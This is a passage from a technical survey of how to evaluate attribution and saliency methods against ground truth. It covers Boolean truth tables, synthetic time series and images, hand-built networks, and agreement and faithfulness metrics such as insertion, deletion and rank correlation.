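Filling in that extra column requires defining relevance for a single case. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so both inputs are needed to establish an output of 1, while a single 0 is enough to establish an output of 0. For OR, both zeros are needed to establish an output of 0, and a single 1 is enough to establish an output of 1. For XOR, both inputs are always needed.

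A set of inputs is sufficient if their values determine the answer regardless of the other inputs' values. The smallest sufficient sets are those with the fewest inputs. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any of its inputs were removed. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* gives general definitions of the smallest sufficient sets and the set of all relevant inputs, and lists the smallest sets for each type of gate.

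Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, replace the yes-or-no lists with a number for each input, its degree of responsibility. This equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change, without altering the output, before changing the input itself alters it. If no such set of changes exists, the input gets 0. For example, in an AND with A on and B off, A gets 0, because A affects the output only when B is on, and switching B on would already alter the output.

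| Gate and values of A, B | Output | Smallest sufficient sets | All relevant inputs | Responsibility of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: 1, 1 | 1 | {A, B} | A, B | 1, 1 |
| AND: 1, 0 | 0 | {B} | B | 0, 1 |
| AND: 0, 0 | 0 | {A} or {B} | A, B | 1/2, 1/2 |
| OR: 0, 0 | 0 | {A, B} | A, B | 1, 1 |
| OR: 1, 0 | 1 | {A} | A | 1, 0 |
| OR: 1, 1 | 1 | {A} or {B} | A, B | 1/2, 1/2 |
| XOR: any values | 0 or 1 | {A, B} | A, B | 1, 1 |

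The two lists differ when the inputs to AND are both zero and when the inputs to OR are both one. In those cases, a method that gives all the credit to A matches a smallest sufficient set but misses a relevant input.

The definitions disagree more on larger formulas. For A OR (B AND C) with all three inputs on, the smallest sufficient set is {A}. All three inputs are relevant, because B and C together would also have been enough. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for each input, while the Shapley values from an all-off reference are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A researcher has to choose one of these standards before scoring the methods, and it should match the quantity they compute.

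Published accounts of the Würzburg definition conflict on whether it counts the inputs of an OR as relevant when both are on. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues say that it counts an input as relevant if that input decides the value of its gate, and they object that this leaves out both inputs in that case. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* describes the same definition as an approximation of the longer list, which would include both. Anyone using the data should first check how the explanation column labels those rows.

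General formulas are harder still to score. Lee and colleagues score plain AND and OR by sharing credit equally among the inputs that would have to change. They give no scores for arbitrary formulas because they found no natural reference value. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compute responsibility for arbitrary formulas by searching the whole truth table, which is feasible only for a small number of inputs.

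### Signals at known positions

Images and time series have too many inputs for a truth table, so researchers usually settle for knowing where the signal is. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a Python package for time series. Each series is the sum of a background, such as random noise, and a pattern specific to its class. The pattern is zero outside a certain time window, which the package records as a mask with 1 for each step inside the window and 0 for each step outside. In Baer's example, each series has 100 steps and contains a 30-step pattern that starts at a random point. The pattern is a smooth bump in one class and an oscillation in the other. For images, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books.

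A mask doesn't give the size or sign of each input's effect. The peak of a bump may matter more than its edges, but the mask marks both with a 1. These datasets also contain irrelevant inputs. In Baer's example, 70 of the 100 steps are background.

FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, provides more detail. Each bird has six parts, such as a beak and wings, and particular combinations of parts define the classes. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain, the ground truth for a part is the fall in the network's output when the part is removed and the background behind it restored. Every part therefore has a score with a size and a sign. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part produces an image similar to those used in training. All pixels within a part still share one score. If either of two parts is enough to identify the class, removing one changes the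 output little, just as flipping one input of an OR changes nothing when both inputs are on.

Even when the signal is placed carefully, the network may not need to use it. Baer warns that generating the data can leave other differences between the classes. Suppose one class has a bump that adds 2 on average to 30 of 100 steps, which raises the average of the series by 0.6. If the researcher then shifts every series to an average of zero, the other 70 steps end up at about −0.6. If the other class has an oscillation that averages zero, its background does not shift, so the background reveals the class. A method that highlights the background may then be right, even though this counts as an error under the mask.

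Images need a similar precaution. In the balanced image set from Lee and colleagues, every combination of background, shape and colour appears equally often, so the background alone does not predict the class.

### Strictly clean data or control inputs

Strictly clean data can test the size and sign of scores and how a method shares credit. They cannot reveal false alarms, meaning scores for inputs that never matter. *Explainable AI for Classification using Probabilistic Logic Inference* (2020) gives an example of such data, using strings of symbols in which every position can be decisive. A position belongs to the correct explanation when its symbol matches the one in a hidden "seed" string.

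Clean data still contain inputs that are irrelevant in a single case. In an AND where A is 1 and B is 0, for example, A is irrelevant because the output would be 0 either way. But a nonzero score for A is not necessarily a mistake. If the reference is the average output over the truth table, the Shapley values are 0.125 for A and −0.375 for B. A's positive score is correct because learning that A is 1, while B is still unknown, raises the chance of an output of 1 from 1/4 to 1/2.

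A control input avoids this ambiguity because it never affects the correct answer. If the network also ignores it, its exact Shapley value is zero, and any other result is an error. For methods whose scores have no natural zero point, control inputs show how irrelevant inputs score in practice. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* uses the highest control input score in each case as a threshold, and the inputs needed to establish the answer should not score below it.

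Most published Boolean datasets include irrelevant inputs. Ten of the twelve inputs in the Würzburg XOR data are irrelevant, and the formulas that Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues tested use between three and ten of twelve inputs. Some datasets with continuous inputs also include irrelevant ones. In the linear task of *AGOP-IxG* (2026), fifteen of the twenty inputs are noise. Unless the researcher reports them separately, results on these datasets therefore combine errors in dividing credit among relevant inputs with errors in crediting irrelevant ones.

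Deleting the irrelevant columns is easy but may leave little to test. Without its ten irrelevant columns, the Würzburg XOR dataset has only four distinct cases, each repeated 1,024 times. A formula that uses all twelve inputs keeps the table large and leaves no input irrelevant. The researcher can then add control inputs to make a second version with the same formula, and compare the scores on the two versions.

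### Independence, balance and scaling

The inputs should be independent. If two inputs always rise and fall together, the network can use either one, and there is no way to tell from the data which it should have used. A complete truth table with one copy of each case guarantees independence, but an incomplete one may not determine the function. For example, without the case where both inputs are on, the tables for XOR and OR are identical.

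The classes should also be about equally common. An AND of twelve inputs outputs 1 in only one of its 4,096 cases, so a network that always outputs 0 is right 99.98% of the time without using any input. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* deals with imbalance by repeating cases from the rarer class in the training data.

Repeating rows makes the inputs dependent. Balancing a two-input AND takes three copies of the case where both inputs are on. B is then on in three quarters of the rows where A is on, but in only half of the rows where A is off. Formulas with naturally equal classes avoid this, such as XOR or a majority vote among three inputs, which gives 1 in four of its eight cases. With continuous inputs, the researcher can balance the classes by setting the threshold at the median of the sum. If repetition is unavoidable, the researcher should repeat rows only in the training data, and methods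 that average over reference points should draw them from the original table.

Scaling determines what a value of zero means. Standardising continuous inputs makes zero the mean and removes differences in units. If on/off inputs have the usual coding of 0 and 1, gradient times input gives every input that is off a score of zero. This is a problem when an AND outputs 0, because the inputs that are off determine that output. Lee and colleagues and *Saliency Methods are Encoders* both solve this by coding off as −1 and on as 1. Zero is then halfway between off and on and never occurs in the data, so occlusion should replace an input with −1 or 1, not with the zero that many programs use by default.

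## Making sure the network uses every input

A network trained on clean data may still ignore some inputs, because several rules can fit the same training cases and training only has to find one. An explanation that gives an ignored input a score of zero is correct, but it is counted as wrong if the ground truth comes from the data. Researchers who trust the data then blame the explanation for something the model did, which *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) calls the blame problem.

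### When a network can ignore an input

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on just two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly. The researchers then showed it each object in a separate image. It classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects, no better than guessing. They concluded that it had learned to use the objects at the edge and ignore those in the centre.

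The example is extreme because either object was enough to identify the class, so the network didn't need to use both. The network got one of the two centre images right, which shows only that it put both in the same class. The central object may still have changed the network's score, but by too little to change the class. Even so, the experiment shows that a network can be 100% accurate without relying on everything its designers meant it to use.

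Zhang and colleagues relate this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the existence of many equally accurate models that use different information. For example, a network that recognises squares might use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* infers that its networks used the shape and not the background, because they reached about 99% accuracy at recognising shapes on crowded scenes. That inference is reasonable, but the accuracy does not show that the networks used every pixel of the shape, as the ground truth mask assumes.

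For on/off inputs, we can calculate how much accuracy a network loses by ignoring one of them. We group the cases of a complete truth table into pairs that differ only in that input. A network that ignores the input gives the same answer to both cases in a pair, so it makes one mistake in every pair whose correct answers differ. These mistakes make up half of all cases in a two-input XOR and a quarter in a two-input AND, but only one in 4,096 in a twelve-input AND.

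### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Ordinary data leave much more room for such differences. In March 2026, Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of decision-tree model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The models' average accuracies were between 79% and 83%. Thackshanaramana compared the models' SHAP scores only on cases where all five made the same prediction, about 68% of the test cases. Of 93,510 comparisons between two models, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models but only 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

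For COMPAS defendants that both the logistic regression and one of the tree models rated high-risk, the main factor was age in the logistic regression and prior convictions in the tree model. Both explanations can be correct because the models compute different functions. In a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from its average, regardless of the other inputs' values. A tree model can also learn interactions between inputs, in which case an input's Shapley value depends on the values of the others too.

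Thackshanaramana also reports perfect agreement between tree models trained on the same data with different random seeds, and treats this as proof that the type of model causes the gap. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models were trained with XGBoost, whose default settings involve no random sampling, so different seeds probably produced the same model.

A smaller comparison in the same study is more relevant to clean data because it included neural networks. For two neural networks, 34.4% of comparisons fell below 0.5, compared with 10.0% for two tree models and 6.7% for two linear models. Thackshanaramana attributes the networks' higher percentage to the random starting weights and the order of training. A researcher who trains one network on clean data and compares its scores with ground truth from the data might therefore get a different result after retraining it.

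When heatmaps change, it can also be hard to tell whether the network or the method caused the change. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays, and all three separated the classes almost perfectly. They compared heatmaps from before and after the last stage of training, using 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, InceptionV3's heatmaps changed least, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another related method, DenseNet201's changed least, with an overlap of 0.69 against 0.64. Since nobody knows which parts of the X-rays these networks use, we can't check either ranking.

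### Training on every case

One remedy is to train on all possible cases and keep only the networks that make no mistakes. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* uses nine logical datasets of 256 to 65,536 cases and bases its main results on 233 networks with 100% accuracy on held-out cases. Schwenke and Atzmueller criticise an earlier test on logical formulas because its models made mistakes and it did not use every combination of inputs. They think that test captured the logic of the dataset but not the models' reasoning.

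The accuracy check should cover the whole table. On the smallest datasets in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, the held-out tenth contains only about 26 cases, which may include few where a given input matters. The paper also includes versions with training and testing on every case, which avoids this problem.

A network that makes no mistakes on a complete truth table must use every input that matters, by the pairing argument above. However, this only settles the network's answers, while attribution methods usually explain the number behind the answer. Take two models with inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, that answer "yes" when f is positive:

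f = a + b − 1.5

f = 3a + b − 3.5

Both formulas compute AND perfectly. When both inputs are on and the reference is zero, the correct relevance scores are (1, 1) for the upper formula and (3, 1) for the lower one. A method that gave equal scores for the lower formula would be wrong, even though AND is symmetric in its inputs.

A control input can affect the number in the same way. If we add 0.1c to the upper formula, where c is also 0 or 1, the answer never changes, but c still affects f, so a score above zero for c is correct. Perfect accuracy therefore shows which inputs the network must use, but not how strongly it uses them or whether it ignores all others. We can largely solve this by training the network to output exactly 0 or 1 and checking its output in every case. The occlusion scores and Shapley values calculated from the table then apply to the network too.

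### Changing an input and measuring the effect

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their ground truth from the network by changing one part of the input and recording the change in output. They argue that this works even for inaccurate models, because it measures how the model behaves, whether or not that behavior is correct.

They applied this to three kinds of data: the table with three inputs, silhouettes made from the FunnyBirds images, and series of distances from each silhouette's outline to its centre. Removing a wing from the bird changes both the silhouette and the series. No method came close to the ground truth on either. The best similarity scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for series.

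These results are hard to interpret because the procedure is itself an attribution method, namely occlusion with a particular choice of parts and replacements. A low similarity may mean only that a method measures something else. For example, when both inputs to an OR are on, this ground truth is zero for both, so a method that gives each input half the credit would count as wrong.

The procedure is more convincing as a check on the network. No table can list every case when inputs are continuous, but a researcher can change each input by various amounts and test whether the output changes as the formula predicts. If it does, the researcher can use the formula to calculate the ground truth for whichever quantity each method computes.

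### Setting the weights by hand

Researchers can also skip training and choose the network's weights themselves. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built an image classifier out of logical operations. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1:

| Operation | Weights | Bias |
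|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 0 |
| NOT | −1 | 1 |

Early layers detect small patterns of pixels, and later layers combine these into larger patterns and then classes. Brandt and colleagues argue that designing a training set that forces a network to use the right features is harder than setting the weights directly, if it is possible at all. They accept that trained networks would be more like those used in practice.

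Even when every weight is known, there is more than one way to divide credit. Brandt and colleagues trace influence backwards from the output, giving both inputs of an AND full influence but dividing the influence of an OR among the inputs that are on. When both inputs are on, occlusion also gives each input of an AND full influence, but it gives the inputs of an OR none. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with an all-off reference would give each input of that AND half. A method can therefore differ from their ground truth without being wrong.

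### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues largely avoided the problem of dividing credit by building a network that counts pixels. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. Within each patch, about half the pixels, chosen at random, keep the background colour. The network has to identify the colour with the most pixels.

To recognise a colour, the network must recognise exact numbers, because a pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The building block is

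G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

which is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The expression ReLU(G_{N−1}(x) − G_N(x)) is therefore 1 only if x is exactly N. The network applies one such detector to each of the three numbers, adds the results, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. The output is 1 only if all three numbers match the colour. Later layers add up these outputs to count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities.

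Adding one coloured pixel raises the count for its colour by 1, wherever the pixel is, so every coloured pixel matters equally. The ground truth is 1 for pixels of the winning colour, −1 for pixels of the other three colours and 0 for background pixels. The other colours get −1 because a higher count for one colour lowers the probabilities of the rest.

However, the equality holds for the counts, not the probabilities. Suppose the counts are 100, 98, 90 and 90. One more pixel of the second-place colour lowers the winner's probability by about 0.15, while one more pixel of a colour with 90 lowers it by about 0.00006. A method that measured these effects perfectly would not give both pixels a score of −1. The choice of output also matters because Zhang and colleagues applied DeepSHAP and integrated gradients to the probabilities but occlusion to the counts, where pixels of other colours don't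 affect the winner's count.

Trained networks respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. To reproduce this, the network also has channels that switch on for any colour other than the four patch colours and the background. These channels feed into the counting layers through random connections.

### Which methods passed

Zhang and colleagues scaled each method's scores to between −1 and 1 and compared them with the ground truth. For pixel j with score aⱼ and ground truth gⱼ, they calculated

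precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Precision is the share of the total score that falls on pixels that matter. Recall measures how close those pixels come to a full score of 1 or −1. The F1 score combines the two as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), and a method needed at least 0.5, a conventional threshold, to pass. A single failure disproves the claim that a method is faithful for every network of a given kind, but passing on one network does not prove it.

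Integrated gradients and occlusion passed only when they used the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), as the reference value. Both failed with the common default of black, (0, 0, 0), although the two colours look nearly the same. Integrated gradients gives background pixels a score of exactly zero when the background is the reference, because they do not differ from it. When black is the reference, they differ from it by 20 in each colour channel and can receive nonzero scores. Occluding a background pixel with black introduces an unfamiliar colour, which disturbs the counts and makes the pixel look important.

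DeepSHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when the researchers ignored signs but failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately. Nearby pixels of the same colour sometimes received opposite signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP is poor at identifying the direction of an effect. But they ran it with black as the reference, the setting that made integrated gradients and occlusion fail, so the wrong reference may have caused some of the sign errors. They do not report a run with the true background.

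The results for LIME depended on how a separate program divided the image into segments, because LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score. LIME failed with the Felzenszwalb segmentation method. With another method, Quickshift, it passed at a threshold of 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6. With the Segment Anything Model, a large neural network for segmentation, it passed at both thresholds.

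Even ideal segments would limit LIME's score here. If every segment matched a patch exactly and every patch received a full score, precision would be 0.5, recall 1 and F1 about 0.67, because half the pixels in each patch have the background colour. Some of LIME's errors on this test are therefore due to the size of its segments and would remain even if it scored them correctly.

Grad-CAM and two mask-based methods also passed, but under easier conditions. Because these methods produce smooth maps of positive evidence, the researchers blurred the ground truth and counted only the pixels of the winning colour.

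### Checking the usual tests of faithfulness

Without ground truth, researchers often test an explanation by changing pixels and watching the output. Insertion and deletion add or remove pixels in order of their scores, while sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of their scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with each test and compared these rankings with the one based on ground truth. They report the following rank correlations:

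| Unfamiliar-input effects | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

They conclude that these tests are unreliable when the altered images contain colours that were not in the network's training data. The output may change because of those colours and not because the removed pixels mattered.

These correlations need to be interpreted with caution. With only eight methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and only one of the six does. The ground truth ranking also differs between the rows, counting only positive pixels in the upper row and all relevant pixels in the lower one. According to the paper's appendix, the network in the lower row is still susceptible to unfamiliar inputs.

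The published rankings do not reproduce the published correlations either. Recalculating from the rankings in the appendix gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 when unfamiliar inputs have unpredictable effects, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 when they do not. In both the published and recalculated correlations, agreement with the ground truth is worse when these effects are present, but the test that appears most reliable differs.

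Another network in the study provides better evidence. It counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Because the background is already black, replacing pixels with black does not introduce an unfamiliar colour. The correlations with the ground truth ranking were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for sensitivity-N, although the comparison included random and constant scores, which are easy to rank last. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation had nearly perfect precision and recall on this network. No pixels have a negative ground truth here, so the result does not show whether DeepSHAP gets signs right.

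### Later hand-built networks

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues extended the approach to many small tests and ran each one on both hand-built and trained networks. Most tests had ten inputs, and the trained networks had three hidden layers of 100 units. They calculated the ground truth by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. The table gives the average squared error for three of the methods, first on the hand-built network and then on the trained one.

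| Test | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| A switch selects another input's weight | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.073 / 0.074 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| AND | 0.094 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.010 / 0.045 |

Errors were usually higher on trained networks than on hand-built ones. Lee and colleagues expected this, because a trained network may not follow the intended rule exactly, so some of the measured error comes from the network. On the cancellation test, however, both gradient-based methods had lower errors on trained networks. In the hand-built network, cancelling an input turns off hidden units and reduces their gradients to zero, so both inputs involved score zero. The researchers suspect that trained networks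 spread the cancellation over many units, so some gradient remains.

One test also revealed a discrepancy in Captum, a popular software library for attribution. Some inputs in this test add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot change the probabilities and should receive no credit. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-built network. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends applying a normalisation step to the scores before the softmax, but Captum applied it to the probabilities. Applying it to the scores instead reduced the error to zero. On the trained networks, the error was only 0.002 even without this correction, so a comparison that used only trained networks would probably not have revealed the problem.

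XAI-Units also includes language models, which cannot be built by hand. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Occlusion gave the trigger word about 8% of the credit on one version of the model, and all of it on a version trained to produce the response more reliably. Much of occlusion's apparent weakness on the less reliable version may therefore have come from the model.

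Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, built both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which use attention to process images. They presented the work in August 2026 and report four problems:

- Methods were not equally faithful for pixels that raise the class score and pixels that lower it.
- Methods highlighted every copy of a pattern even when only some copies affected the output.
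- Methods explained nonlinear relationships incorrectly.
- Methods did not show when an image belonged to a class because something was absent.

The imbalance between positive and negative pixels fits the earlier results of Brandt and colleagues, who found that SmoothGrad had a precision of 0.70 for pixels that raised the class score but 0.47 for pixels that lowered it. Highlighting copies that do not affect the output is a clear error for a method meant to measure contributions to that output. Failing to show absence is less clearly an error, because if the reference value also means "absent", integrated gradients correctly assigns zero to an absent feature. A reader who wants to know about absence needs a different reference value.

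### Whether hand-built networks are a fair test

The main objection to hand-built networks is that they do not resemble trained ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that theirs does not fully behave like a trained network, although one of their designs has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Lee and colleagues accept that results on their networks may not carry over to real use. Zhang and colleagues also show heatmaps from a network trained on photographs. These heatmaps look consistent with the paper's findings but cannot confirm them, because nobody knows which pixels the network used.

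They reply that a method that fails in a simple, controlled setting cannot be trusted in a complicated one. This is a strong argument against the claim that a method works on every network. It is a weaker basis for predicting how a method will perform on trained networks, because a hand-built network can be simple to understand but hard to explain with gradients. The colour detector, for example, drops from 1 to 0 when any of a pixel's three numbers changes by one. The cancellation test in XAI-Units likewise made gradient-based methods look worse than they did on trained networks.

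A failure on a hand-built network is therefore most informative when researchers can trace its cause and check whether trained networks share it. They can do this for the Captum discrepancy, because the same code runs on every network, and for the finding about reference values, because the formula for integrated gradients is the same for all networks. They can't do it from the F1 scores alone, so a ranking based on those scores may not hold for other networks.

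For a small clean dataset, researchers can combine these approaches. They can first run each method on a hand-built network that computes the same rule, to catch errors in the software and settings. They can then train several networks from different random starting weights and keep those whose outputs match the table in every case. If two methods disagree in the same way on all of these networks, the disagreement is unlikely to come from the particular rule that one network learned.

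## Scoring agreement and ruling out computational error

Two methods can agree perfectly on one measure and poorly on another. In the earlier example, f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3), gradient times input gives (2, 6, 6) and integrated gradients from zero gives (2, 3, 3). These scores have a correlation of exactly 1, although they add up to 14 and 8. The gradient gives (2, 3, 2) and integrated gradients from (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 2, 3). These have a correlation of about 0.19 and rank different inputs highest, although each method correctly computes what it is defined to compute. A researcher therefore has to know what a measure leaves out before treating its result as agreement or disagreement.

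### Measures that compare two methods

Top-k overlap takes the k inputs with the largest absolute scores from each method and measures the share that the two lists have in common. A cut-off makes sense for a photograph with thousands of irrelevant pixels, but when every input matters, k is arbitrary because there are no irrelevant inputs to exclude. For the gradient and integrated gradients from (1, 1, 1), the overlap is 0 when k is 1 and 1 when k is 3. When k is 2, it depends on how the software breaks the gradient's tie between x₁ and x₃.

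Overlap can also look high by chance. Two random lists of k out of d inputs share k/d of their entries on average. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for the seven COMPAS inputs, so random lists would overlap by 0.71 on average and no two lists could overlap by less than 0.6. They counted any overlap below 0.75, a threshold barely above chance, as a non-trivial disagreement.

Sign agreement is the share of inputs to which both methods give the same sign. Krishna and colleagues count only inputs that appear in both top-k lists, but counting all inputs makes more sense on data with no irrelevant ones. Signs can differ without either method being wrong. For example, if inputs are coded as −1 and 1, gradient times input reverses the gradient's sign for every input equal to −1.

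Rank correlation compares the order of all the inputs, so it needs no k. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version takes the number of pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation is too harsh. In their invented example, two methods score the words in "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06, and the other gives them scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01. Both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. Kendall's rank correlation is −0.43, but Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99. They prefer Pearson correlation because the order of six unimportant words hardly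 matters.

That argument is weaker on clean data. If all seven inputs have real effects, the methods disagree about the order of six of them, and one large score keeps the Pearson correlation high despite this. Adding a constant to one method's scores or multiplying them by a positive number also leaves the correlation unchanged. Multiplying (2, 3, 3) by 4 and subtracting 6 gives (2, 6, 6), so the two sets correlate perfectly.

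| Measure | (2, 6, 6) and (2, 3, 3) | (2, 3, 2) and (0, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 1 if ties break the same way | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Sign agreement, counting zero as its own sign | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation, either version | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.19 |
| Average absolute difference | 2 | 1.33 |

Only the last row shows that gradient times input counts the product x₂x₃ twice. The absolute difference is therefore the best measure for two relevance methods that divide the same change in output among the inputs. It is meaningless for comparing the gradient with integrated gradients, because the gradient is a rate of change and integrated gradients is an amount.

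These measures compare scores within one case. A researcher can also correlate the two methods' scores for one input across many cases, and the result can differ greatly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 2, gradient times input gives (4, 6, 6) and integrated gradients from zero gives (4, 3, 3), so the correlation within the case drops from 1 to −1. But the correlation across cases is 1 for each input, because the two methods always give x₁ the same score, and gradient times input always gives x₂ and x₃ twice the score that integrated gradients does. Correlation across cases shows whether two methods' scores change together as an input's effect changes, but not whether the methods divide credit among the inputs in the same way. It is also undefined when a score doesn't vary, as with the gradient of x₁, which is always 2.

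Correlations within a case are unreliable when there are few inputs. If two methods gave three inputs random scores from a normal distribution, their correlation would exceed 0.9 in about one case in seven. On small clean datasets, the researcher should therefore report the whole distribution of correlations over cases, not the result from a single case.

### Measures that compare scores with a mask

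Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced two measures for comparing a heatmap with a mask of the relevant pixels. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies inside the mask:

mass accuracy = (sum of scores inside the mask) / (sum of all scores)

Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask. Both measures require non-negative scores. Arras and colleagues tested ten methods on computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The mask marks the sphere, and the plain grey background carries no information.

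If every input is relevant, the mask covers all of them and the sum inside the mask equals the total. Mass accuracy is then 1 for any scores that are not all zero, including random ones. A method that gave our three inputs (100, 0, 0) would also score 1. Rank accuracy and precision, the share of selected inputs that are relevant, are always 1 too. Recall, the share of relevant inputs that the method selects, becomes the share of all inputs selected, so a method can score 1 by selecting every input.

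These measures were built to detect credit given to irrelevant inputs, so they have nothing to detect here. They are still useful for individual rows of a truth table where some inputs don't matter, if the mask follows a stated definition of relevance. For the other rows, the researcher needs the correct size of each effect and a measure of error, such as the average squared difference.

### Removal tests

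The insertion and deletion tests do not need ground truth. Deletion starts from the full input and removes the highest-scoring inputs first. If the order is good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a reference, such as a blurred image, and adds the highest-scoring inputs first. The output should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

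Our function shows that the order that scores better on one test can score worse on the other, even when every input matters. The table gives the outputs after zero, one, two and three steps, starting from (1, 2, 3) and using zero as the reference.

| Order | Deletion | Average | Insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 8, 2, 2, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 6, 8 | 3.5 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 8, 2, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0, 0, 2, 8 | 2.5 |
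| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 8, 6, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 2, 2, 8 | 3 |

The order x₂, x₁, x₃ is best for deletion and worst for insertion. Removing x₂ makes the product zero, so removing x₃ afterwards has no effect and x₁ should come next. When adding inputs, x₂ has no effect without x₃, so the two should be added consecutively. Neither test is faulty, but they favor different orders. Both also use only the order of the scores. Gradient times input and integrated gradients rank the inputs identically here, so they get the same result despite their different totals.

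Both tests assume that the output changes because information was removed, not because the altered input is unfamiliar to the network. That assumption can fail, as the hand-built colour network showed. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the results also depend on how much of the image each step replaces, what replaces it, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the correct one. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce a confident prediction along that particular sequence of images.

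A complete truth table avoids the problem of strange inputs, because switching an input's value always gives another row of the table. The choice of reference and the treatment of interactions still affect the result.

Remove-and-retrain is another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. The researcher removes the top-scoring inputs from every case and trains a new network on the altered data. If the explanation method found the important inputs, this network should be less accurate than one trained after random removal. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the change in the data, although it takes a lot of computation.

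The retraining test assumes that the new network relies on the same information as the original. Arras and colleagues object that this tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. For example, if either of two inputs is enough to determine the answer and the original network uses only one, a correct explanation gives that one the top score. When that input is removed, a retrained network can use the other without losing accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test.

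The pattern of removal can also reveal the answer. Suppose a method ranks x₁ highest in every "yes" case and x₂ highest in every "no" case. If a removed input has a recognisable value, such as a zero that never otherwise occurs, the new network can predict the answer from which input is missing. Accuracy would then stay high no matter how important the removed inputs were.

### When criteria of faithfulness disagree

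Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask why tests of this kind contradict each other and how anyone should choose among them. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs that the criterion compares with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The criteria fall into three groups:

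- The scores should predict how much the output changes.
- Changing the top-scoring inputs should change the output.
- The top-scoring inputs should be enough to keep the output high, or changing the others should have little effect.

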